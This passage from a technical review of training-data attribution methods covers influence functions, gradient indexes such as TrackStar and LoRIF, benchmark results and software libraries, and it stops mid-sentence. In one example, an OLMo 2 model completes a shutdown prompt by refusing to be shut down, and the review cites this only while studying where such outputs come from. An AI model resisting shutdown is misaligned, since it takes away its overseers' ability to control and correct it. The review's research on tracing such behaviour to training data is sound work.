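The best-known negative results come from image models. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested influence functions on datasets from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the choice of test example and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training.

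These experiments did not include language models, but Li, Zhao and colleagues later found that influence functions performed poorly on them too. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the original form of influence functions works badly in practice.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates often fail to predict retraining. They attribute most of the mismatch to differences between what the formula estimates and what retraining measures:

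- Retraining starts from new random parameters, while the formula describes a shift away from the finished ones. A large network has many equally good solutions, so the two can end up far apart.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values, whereas retraining lets them move freely.
- Developers usually stop training early. If researchers continue training without one example, the model also improves on all the others, and this can hide the effect of the removal.

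The other two sources of the mismatch are actual errors, one from the linear approximation and one from approximating the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues measured all five sources on tasks that included image classification and language modeling. For most networks, the two errors were at most a tenth the size of the other differences.

They therefore compare influence functions with the proximal Bregman response function, described in the previous section, instead of with retraining. If $\theta_s$ stands for the finished parameters and $h_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's output on example $i$, this function gives the parameters that minimize

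$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the outputs, and the last term penalizes changes to the parameters. $D$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that depends on the loss. When the loss is half the squared error, $D$ is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example.

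In the model that outputs the average of 1, 2 and 6, removing the 6 without damping means minimizing $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2 - \frac{1}{6}(\theta-6)^2$. The minimum is at 1.5, which retraining also gives. For a neural network, the minimum and the retrained result generally differ. Influence estimates then closely match the response function but not retraining, so Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining.

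Whether the response function is a suitable standard depends on what someone wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, and arguably better than leave-one-out retraining when training stopped early. But a developer who wants to know whether filtering out certain documents would have prevented a behavior needs to know what retraining would do. A close match with the response function shows that the approximations work, but not whether they predict the effect of retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of groups of examples, also measures accuracy against the response function, so its results do not show that its estimates predict retraining.

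Reinforcement learning complicates the choice further because changing one training example can change what the model generates later, and therefore the data it trains on (*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, 2026). Removing the example from a saved log and keeping everything else fixed would miss this part of its influence.

### Where simpler methods do as well

The DATE-LM benchmark tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: finding unsafe training examples, tracing facts and selecting training data. Jiao and colleagues included several baselines that do not measure influence, such as BM25 and representation similarity, which compares the vectors a model computes internally for two texts.

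The first task used models fine-tuned on a mixture of 10,000 harmless conversations and fewer than 100 unsafe examples. The methods had to find those unsafe examples, using other unsafe examples as queries. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to harmful requests. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.01 or less for a random ranking. LESS is a gradient method developed for choosing fine-tuning data.

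| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1B, harder version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | not run | not run |

With the larger model, representation similarity found nearly all of the planted examples and clearly outperformed the gradient methods. All four methods did worse in the harder version because they confused refusals with similar harmful answers. WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe text without reference to any trained model, scored 0.827 in the easier version and 0.817 in the harder one. A developer who only wants to remove unsafe examples would do better with a classifier. Still, Jiao and colleagues report that safety improved when they removed the 30 examples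 LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, so the LESS scores contained useful information.

Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests of fact tracing, including that of Chang and colleagues, favored word matching because the supporting passages shared so many words with the queries. To reduce the overlap, they replaced names in the passages with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. Gradient methods looked better in this test. They measured recall, the share of supporting passages that appeared in the top 50 results. With Pythia 1B, the gradient method LESS reached 0.500, compared with 0.376 for representation similarity and 0.305 for BM25, a word-matching method.

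Jiao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B do not support their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines on this task. Gradient similarity had a recall of 0.626, almost the same as the representation similarity baseline at 0.625, and LESS, another attribution method, had a recall of only 0.491. The advantage over word matching is more convincing, since BM25 had a recall of 0.313.

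To test data selection, researchers briefly continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on the text that each method chose, then averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. When training resumed from a checkpoint at 30,000 steps, the average was 49.83 for random text and 50.26 for both BM25 and gradient similarity. Gradient similarity used 11 times as much computation. A classifier that identifies educational text reached 50.63 with almost no extra computation.

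A model fine-tuned on data selected by gradient similarity scored 58.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9, and a weighted form of representation similarity scored 62.4. The random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so a difference of one point may be noise.

Methods that use length normalization, and so compare only the directions of vectors, usually did noticeably better than methods that also count length, including EK-FAC. This may be because a few examples with very large gradients would otherwise rank highly for every query.

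### Attribution decay

All of these tests assume that some part of the training data made a measurable difference. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested whether single images make such a difference to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. For a generated image, they produced the versions the model would have generated if each unit of training data were removed in turn. The image's counterfactual radius is the largest difference between the original and any of these versions. If the radius is close to zero, no single unit was necessary for that image.

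Researchers built ensembles of separately trained diffusion models and averaged their predictions, because retraining a model for every omitted unit of training data would have taken too much compute. Each ensemble member trained on a different selection of the data, so they could remove an image's influence by dropping every member that trained on it.

For instance, with four members, each image can be assigned to a different pair, which allows six images. Dropping members 1 and 2 removes the image assigned to that pair, but every other image is still assigned to at least one remaining member. With 20 members, assigning each unit to a different set of 10 could separate up to 184,756 units.

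Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on subsets of seven image collections, ranging from 256 to 162,770 images. The average counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, an effect they call attribution decay. The power law fit pixel differences better ($R^2 = 0.85$) than differences in content as measured by another neural network ($R^2 = 0.59$). The decay also occurred when each unit of training data was all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

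The researchers checked two other explanations for the decline. To see whether the ensembles themselves caused it, they retrained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, each without one image, and found the same decline between training sets of 256 and 1,024 images, which is only a small part of the range. The decline could also occur because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To keep the share constant, they divided a dataset into 96 random parts and removed one part at a time. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

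Similarity also became a worse guide to influence as the training set grew. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image whose closest match was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of his paintings, the image hardly changed. For a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the works of the painter of the closest match produced a clearly different image.

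They did not test language models. They suspect that the decay comes from redundancy, because a large dataset contains the same useful features in many places, so they expect it in other kinds of models too. This explanation fits the Space Needle example, where many pages give the same date, and the low influence of individual sequences in Anthropic's models. But it remains a conjecture for text, and the rate of decay varied even between image collections.

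An average can also hide exceptions. Dai and Gifford note that image models trained on around a billion pictures still produce near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million. A language model's output may likewise depend on a single document if it reproduces a rare passage or a fact found only in that document.

The results are less informative about groups. Dai and Gifford limit their conclusion to single units and accept that attribution to larger subsets, which the LDS and most removal tests measure, can work. Their findings for artists suggest that removing everything by one author may often be too little. However, they grouped images by person, by artist or at random, never by relevance to a particular output, so they did not test anything like removing every page that mentions both the Space Needle and the 1962 fair.

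They also suggest that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute, since fewer copies would remain to compensate for a missing one. A fair test of a passage's influence in a text corpus should at least remove all its copies together.

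## Stored gradient indexes

Researchers who use EK-FAC must recompute the gradient of every candidate training passage for each new batch of queries. To avoid this, they can build a stored gradient index by computing each training gradient once, compressing it and saving it to disk. For each later query, they then compute only the query's gradient and compare it with the saved ones.

Storing gradients saves money because disk space is cheap compared with computation. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) priced an A100 processor at about $4 an hour and a terabyte of storage at about $0.03 an hour. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 processor-hours, or about $45,000, to score a billion tokens of text for 256 queries to Llama 3 8B. Their own index of the same text takes up 3.5 TB and costs about $77 a month to store.

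An index is valid for only one checkpoint, because the gradients change whenever the parameters do. Methods for building an index differ mainly in how they compress the gradients, and so in how much accuracy they lose for a given amount of disk space.

### Random projection

Full gradients are too large to store. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per number, so the gradients for the 365 million passages of C4 would take almost 6 million terabytes.

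Random projection replaces a gradient with a much shorter list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with random weights that stay the same for every gradient. On average, this preserves the dot product of two gradients. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. The weights (1, 1) give sums of 4 and 1, whose product is 4. The weights (1, −1) give sums of 2 and 3, whose product is 6, so the two products average to the original 5.

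With $k$ random sums, the typical error in the estimated dot product is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths. For 4,096 sums, the error is about 1/64 of that product, which is small compared with the dot product of two similar gradients but can exceed that of two weakly related ones.

If $P$ is the matrix of random weights, the influence formula becomes, apart from its sign,

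$$(P\nabla f)^\top (PHP^\top)^{-1} (P\nabla L).$$

The curvature matrix in the middle now has only $k$ rows and columns, so a computer can invert it directly.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. It treats the trained network's output as linear in the parameters, which turns attribution into a logistic regression problem. Statisticians already had a good approximation of the effect of removing one example from such a regression. TRAK averages the result over a handful of trained models. On an image task and a language task, it scored as well on the LDS (introduced in the same paper) as a method that trains thousands of models, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster. The paper's fact-tracing experiment used a fine-tuned language model with 300 million parameters.

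TRAK is hard to apply to much larger models because of its projection. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 sums, the random weights alone would take up 128 TB. Computing the sums can also take longer than computing the gradient.

*GraSS* (2025) reduces this work by discarding most of the gradient's entries and compressing the rest with a projection whose weights are mostly zero. In a test on a small image classifier with 8,192 stored numbers per example, compression took 0.4 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for a conventional projection. The LDS fell only from 0.475 to 0.455.

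### Projecting each layer from both sides

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, makes projection cheap by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient is the product of the layer's inputs $a_t$ and the slopes $s_t$ at its outputs, as in K-FAC. LoGra shortens these two lists separately and multiplies only the short versions:

$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\, s_t)(P_{\text{in}}\, a_t)^\top = P_{\text{out}} \Big(\sum_t s_t a_t^\top\Big) P_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

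The right-hand side is the full gradient, projected from both sides. The left-hand side gives the same result without ever building the full gradient.

In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the gradient has 4 million entries. If LoGra shortens each list to 32 numbers, it stores a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries. This takes 160,000 random weights, whereas an ordinary projection to 1,024 numbers would need 4.1 billion.

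On one A100, LoGra processed about 4,700 tokens per second, so a billion tokens would take around 59 hours. It then compared 79,000 pairs of queries and training passages per second, while EK-FAC compared 12. Choe and colleagues report this as a 6,500-fold improvement, which overstates the advantage over the best version of EK-FAC. Their EK-FAC program held only four queries in memory, so 256 queries required 64 passes over the text. Grosse and colleagues had already compressed query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once. With that technique, a single pass of roughly 180 processor-hours might have been enough for all 256 queries, but the next batch would still have required another pass.

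In retraining tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than TRAK and plain gradient similarity where those two were tested. Choe and colleagues argue that projection should reduce accuracy only modestly, because damping already weakens directions of low curvature and a projection can leave those directions out. Projections chosen to keep the directions of highest curvature improved the scores on the image tasks but not on GPT-2, so they used random projections for the larger models.

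This result may be compatible with the ASTRA experiments, in which discarding low-curvature directions made scores much worse, because the comparisons were different. Choe and colleagues compared two compressed versions of the same size, while the ASTRA experiments compared discarding the directions with keeping them. High-curvature directions may be the best ones to keep when space is short, even though low-curvature ones also contain useful information.

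Choe and colleagues gave only examples for Llama 3 8B, with no retraining test. For a response about a product for manipulating dreams, the search returned a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The indexed text came from OpenWebText, a public web corpus, and they could only assume that Llama 3 had trained on most of it. If it had not, the scores would describe what the model could learn from the text rather than what it learned.

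### TrackStar's corrections

Chang and colleagues indexed a whole pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two passes over C4, which has 160 billion tokens, and stored a compressed gradient for every passage. Their method, TrackStar, prepares each gradient in four steps:

1. It divides every entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, the optimizer's estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. The correction comes before projection, because afterwards each stored number mixes many parameters.
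2. It groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks, separates attention from feed-forward parameters, and projects each of the 16 resulting matrices to 64 by 64. This leaves 65,536 numbers per passage.
3. It multiplies the result by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is an approximation of the curvature.
4. It rescales the result to length 1 (length normalization).

The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors, one for the query and one for the training passage.

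The unusual part is $R$, which combines a matrix computed from training gradients with one computed from query gradients:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}.$$

When a researcher asks about many buildings with the prompt "X opened in the year:", the gradients of these queries share a large part that reflects the form of the question, so passages with a similar form would rank highly for every building. $R_{\text{eval}}$ reduces the weight of this shared part. Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that this reduction affects about 1,000 of the 65,536 components. A different task needs a new $R$ but can use the same projected gradients.

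Chang and colleagues tested each correction by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 facts. The table gives the tail-patch score, in percentage points, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across facts of 1 divided by the rank of the first result that states the fact. Gecko is a text-embedding model, which compares passages by meaning.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
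|---|---|---|
| Projected gradients only | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| With rescaling to length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| With rescaling and optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| With rescaling and ordinary curvature | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| With all three | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (all three, with mixed curvature) | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |

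Rescaling made the largest difference. The effects of the optimizer correction and the curvature matrix partly overlap, so using both added little until Chang and colleagues adapted the curvature matrix to the task.

One study's own version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking the right sentences from about 300 candidates, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million. A good result on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a corpus.

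The TrackStar index of C4 takes up 87 TB. An infini-gram index of the same corpus, at 7 bytes per token, would need about 1.1 TB. For the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the scores began to level off at 65,536 numbers per passage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still rising at that size, but Chang and colleagues did not have the resources to build a larger index.

### Stating a fact and influencing the model

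The table shows a large gap between factual support and influence. BM25 and Gecko had much higher reciprocal ranks than TrackStar, but training on TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on theirs. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than TrackStar's.

Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched all of C4. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact among its first ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

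For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results stated the fact. Roughly another 40% matched at least part of one name, which can help the model guess. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who had campaigned for human rights in Ethiopia. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess. Other results were irrelevant. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

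These passages can also help explain errors. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions where the model's answer didn't match the answer key. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key had "comedian". For most of the other errors, the passages only partly matched the names, which suggests the model was guessing from incomplete information.

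A passage that taught the model a fact early in training can have a low tail-patch score now, so the gap does not show that models learn facts mainly from text that doesn't state them. The results are consistent with this explanation. For facts the model already answered correctly, training on sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 0.32 points, less than half of TrackStar's 0.69. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.10 and 1.42, a much smaller relative difference.

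The gap narrowed as models improved, because TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact when models were larger or further into training. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that contains the fact. The gap was still wide in their largest model, which completed only 32.4% of the factual prompts correctly.

Text search is better for checking whether a corpus contains a claim. A gradient index is more useful for finding text that would make the model more likely to state the claim, whether or not that text contains it.

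### Rank-1 factors

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses the stored matrices a second time to make room for larger projections. It approximates each matrix with a rank-1 matrix, which is the product of a column and a row. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) equals the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2).

A 32 by 32 projection has 1,024 numbers. Its rank-1 form has 64, with 32 in the column $u$ and 32 in the row $v$. The saving grows with the size of the projection. A 256 by 256 projection has 65,536 numbers, and its rank-1 form has 512. The rank-1 form of a 512 by 512 projection takes the same space that LoGra needs for a 32 by 32 one.

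Comparing two gradients also takes less computation, because the dot product of two rank-1 matrices is the product of two short dot products, $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$.

Real gradients are not rank-1, so the rank-1 form loses much of their detail. Measured by the sum of squared entries, it captured only 30% to 39% of the gradient for GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% for Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues could also store several columns and rows per matrix to preserve more detail, but at equal storage, enlarging the projection improved the LDS more.

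### Truncated SVD and the Woodbury identity

The size of the curvature matrix is another problem with larger projections, because it has an entry for every pair of stored numbers. For one layer of GPT-2 small with a 192 by 768 projection, the matrix would take up 87 GB.

Li and colleagues approximate it using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which the training gradients are largest. They keep only the $r$ strongest directions, which form the columns of $V_r$, and the strength $\sigma_i$ of each. The curvature along direction $i$ is $\sigma_i^2$. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for updating an inverse, then gives

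$$(V_r \Sigma_r^2 V_r^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - V_r D_r V_r^\top\right),$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the diagonal matrix of the strengths and $D_r$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$. The program never has to build the full matrix or invert it. With $r = 4{,}096$, the directions for the layer above take up 2.4 GB.

In the earlier two-parameter model, the curvatures were 0.99 and 0.01, so with a damping of 0.01 the correct multipliers are 1 and 50. If LoRIF keeps only the stronger direction, the multipliers are 1 and 100. The weaker direction still contributes to the scores, but LoRIF treats it as having no curvature apart from the damping, which exaggerates the influence of examples that depend on it.

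In a timing test on GPT-2 small, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer a batch of queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients from disk. Rank-1 factors reduced the total to 11 seconds, and the SVD reduced it to 7.

### Accuracy and storage compared

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, was small enough for Li and colleagues to retrain and measure the LDS. They used 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07 GB.

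| Method | LDS | Storage | Time to answer queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB, without gradients | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| LoGra, larger index | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 37 minutes |
| LoRIF, larger index | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 6 hours |
| LoGra, smaller index | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 19 minutes |
| LoRIF, smaller index | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 48 minutes |

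EK-FAC was the most accurate but took 20 hours per batch of queries. LoGra processed the same batch in three and a half minutes, but it had a lower LDS and needed a very large index. The training text has 119 million tokens, or 0.24 GB in tokenized form, so LoGra's larger index is about 2,600 times the size of the text.

LoRIF's advantage depends on the size of its index. With the smaller index, it nearly matched LoGra using about a ninth of the space. With the larger one, it was somewhat more accurate but slower to query, and it took six hours to prepare because Li and colleagues stored 32 columns and rows per matrix instead of one.

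With an index as large as LoGra's, TrackStar reached an LDS of 0.262, a third lower than EK-FAC's. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a separate test with a fine-tuned GPT-2, where TrackStar scored 0.184 and EK-FAC 0.257. TrackStar's corrections were meant for finding the sources of facts, and the LDS does not measure how well a method does that.

For larger models, Li and colleagues indexed fine-tuning data and used 1,000 of each model's responses as queries. Retraining required too much compute, so they measured the tail-patch score instead.

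| Model and data | Method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time to answer queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 0.55 | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF, small index | 0.50 | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF, large index | 0.99 | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 72 hours |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 0.18 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 180 hours |
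| | LoRIF, small index | 0.26 | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 186 hours |
| | LoRIF, large index | 0.39 | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 200 hours |

On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF reduced the index to a twentieth of its size with only a small loss in quality, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. With a larger projection, it scored almost twice as high as LoGra and used less than half the space.

These scores are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, because Li and colleagues trained on all the retrieved examples in one step and chose the learning rate by hand. Two other tests give some independent support for ranking LoRIF above LoGra. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the relevance of each method's top result for OLMo-3-7B on a scale from 1 to 5, and LoRIF averaged 3.04 to LoGra's 2.49. In the second, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a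 set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.40, and LoGra's at 0.36.

Compression does not shorten the preparation, because every training gradient must still be computed once. For Apertus-70B, this took more than a week on two H200 processors, even though Li and colleagues truncated each example to 512 tokens. After truncation, the two fine-tuning datasets contain at most about 2 billion tokens each, compared with the 160 billion that TrackStar covered. Li and colleagues say they have not tested LoRIF on full pretraining corpora.

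### Software

Four open-source libraries for language models cover most of these methods. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest, released in September 2026, and compares it with the other three.

| Library | What it can store | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | curvature estimates, but no reusable training gradients | 8 billion parameters |
| LogIX | gradients projected with LoGra | 32 billion |
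| Bergson | full or projected gradients, per passage or per token | 12 billion |
| dattri-LLM | full or projected gradients, or the lists of inputs and slopes that produce them | 110 billion |

Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC, so it suits a small number of questions that a researcher can ask all at once. LogIX comes from the developers of LoGra. They write that it works with FSDP, a common way of splitting a model across several processors, but Liu and colleagues report that it does not. Anyone whose model is too large for one processor should first test whether LogIX works with FSDP.

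Bergson, from EleutherAI, offers the widest choice of methods, including the first open-source version of TrackStar. It can search an index exactly or use an approximate search that is faster on large indexes. It can also score training text while reading it and save only the scores, which takes little space but requires the queries to be chosen in advance. Quirke and colleagues timed gradient collection with Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters on 10 million tokens.

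dattri-LLM can store the lists of inputs and slopes, which reproduce the gradient exactly. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the lists take up 5,000 numbers per token, which is less than the full gradient for any passage shorter than 800 tokens. For each operation, the library estimates whether using the lists or the full gradient takes less computation. It can also save gradients during an ordinary training run, which computes them anyway, but those gradients come from many versions of the model, so they cannot simply replace an index of the final checkpoint.

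In tests by Liu and colleagues, dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It was faster than Bergson and Kronfluence partly because those two used uncompressed curvature estimates. The test of a 110-billion-parameter model ran on four H200 GPUs but covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens. It shows that the model fits in memory, but doesn't show that anyone has indexed a large corpus with it.

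Liu and colleagues compare the libraries' speed and features but not their maintenance, which matters for an index that a laboratory intends to use for years. Bergson has an MIT license, which permits almost any use, and installs as a standard Python package. The dattri-LLM code is online, but its official release is planned for after a conference or journal accepts the paper. Before choosing a library, a laboratory should check how recently its developers updated it and whether other software can read its files.

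## Attribution methods that need no gradient index

Several methods avoid building and storing a gradient index by comparing the model's internal representations, perturbing the model and recording how its losses change, or recomputing the training run. Another approach doesn't use the model at all and instead has a second language model read the candidate texts.

### Similarity of internal representations

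When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector for every token. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* averages one layer's vectors over the text and scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its average and the query's. The method needs no gradients, and the averages are small enough to save. A finer version would use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits these vectors into separate patterns called features, and compare the features of the two texts.

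In the DATE-LM benchmark, representation similarity found nearly all of the unsafe examples planted in the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B, but it is much worse at predicting the effect of retraining. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had an LDS of only about 0.01 to 0.02 when a model with half a billion parameters was fine-tuned on three instruction datasets. The results are compatible because planted examples resemble the queries, while the examples that determine the LDS may not.

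Dagli and colleagues also fine-tuned models on web text mixed with copies of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They then searched for the copies with AirRep, a text encoder trained for attribution. AirRep found 89.8% of the copies when the model had memorized the problem and 94.2% when it had not. AirRep was detecting identical text, whether or not the text had affected the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses a model's own representations to find related training data, accordingly makes no claim about influence.

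### Measuring groups of examples

Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, estimates the effects of a few hundred overlapping groups of training examples and computes a score for each example from those estimates.

1. It assigns each training example to several random subsets.
2. For each subset $k$, it learns a small matrix $a_k$ that changes the model's output roughly as extra training on that subset would. The model's own parameters stay fixed. If $o(x)$ is the original output and $h(x)$ the vector at a chosen layer, the new output is $o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k$, where $B$ is a small network that all subsets share.
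3. For a query, it applies each matrix in turn and records how much the loss falls. This gives a list of measurements, $y$.
4. It looks for example scores $w$ that add up to these measurements. If $M$ records which examples are in which subsets, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The last term adds up the absolute sizes of the scores, so it favors explanations that involve few examples. Suppose six documents are each in a different pair of four subsets. The loss falls by 0.2 for subsets 1 and 3 and does not change for the other two. A score of 0.2 for the document in subsets 1 and 3 explains this. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 for three other documents would also explain it, but their absolute sizes add up to 0.6, so the method chooses the single document.

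If about 50 examples out of 11.4 million matter for a query, the theory requires around 617 measurements, up to a constant factor. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets at that scale, but could not directly check whether the subsets had the property the theory assumes.

The table gives the LDS for four fine-tuning datasets and for a model with 1.38 billion parameters that they pretrained on 18.2 billion tokens.

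| Method | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.074 |
| TF-IDF word matching | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.089 |
| LoGra | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.248 | 0.114 |
| AirRep | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.461 | not run |
| STRIDE | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.400 | 0.167 |

In the pretraining test, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100 processor, compared with 24 hours for representation similarity and an estimated 52 hours for LoGra. STRIDE also had the best score, though its correlation of 0.167 is still weak.

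Dagli and colleagues' training procedure uses no retrained models, although they write that they fit the matrices to the results of retraining, which would give the scores a causal basis. The procedure raises the probability of each subset's text and penalizes changes to the output on other text, which is only a guess at what retraining would do. The method also assumes that the effects of examples add up, and nobody has extended it to reinforcement learning.

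One of Dagli and colleagues' examples resembles Anthropic's shutdown query. OLMo 2 7B completed the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down. STRIDE ranked advice for federal contractors on a US government shutdown as the most influential text. This ranking could reflect a real effect of shared wording, like the matches that Grosse and colleagues found for their smallest model, or it could be an error. Dagli and colleagues do not report a retraining test of this example.

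### Training on the output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) introduces DABGO, which measures how training on the model's output would change the loss on each training text, the reverse of the usual approach. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to learn the generated text and the other to unlearn it. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

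The reversal works because the influence formula is symmetric. A small step to learn the output $\hat{x}$ changes the loss on a training text $z$ in proportion to

$$\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1} \nabla L(\hat{x}),$$

and exchanging $z$ and $\hat{x}$ gives the same number. Here $F$ is an estimate of the curvature with one value per parameter, which is cruder than EK-FAC.

Once DABGO has $F$, it needs only the losses of training texts, not their gradients. But for every new output, it needs two new copies of the model and must run the whole corpus through each. Computing a loss without a gradient takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step, so each output takes about two-thirds of the computation of a training pass. EK-FAC, by contrast, can share one pass among many queries. DABGO's score has no sign, so it does not show whether a text made the output more or less likely.

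Berdoz and colleagues tested two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books. They used a version of the tail-patch score that measures the relative change in the output's probability, whether up or down. With ten Wikipedia texts per query, DABGO scored 78%, BM25 57%, TrackStar 8.9% and random texts 8.8%. With one text, BM25 scored 159% and DABGO 134%. On the books, where the aim was to trace style, the embedding model Gecko scored highest with one text, and DABGO scored highest by a wide margin with 20.

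These results probably overstate DABGO's performance, because its score and the tail-patch score both measure the effect of a few extra training steps. TrackStar ran without the query-specific part of its curvature matrix, which may partly explain its poor result. In a fairer test, which covered only four outputs, Berdoz and colleagues removed between 20 and 100 of the top-ranked book passages and retrained the model. Removing the passages ranked highest by DABGO raised the loss on the output more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods.

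### Sampling nearby models

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, collect many slightly different versions of the trained model and check whether the loss on a training text rises and falls together with the loss on the query. The influence of text $z_i$ on a measurement $\phi$ is the negative covariance

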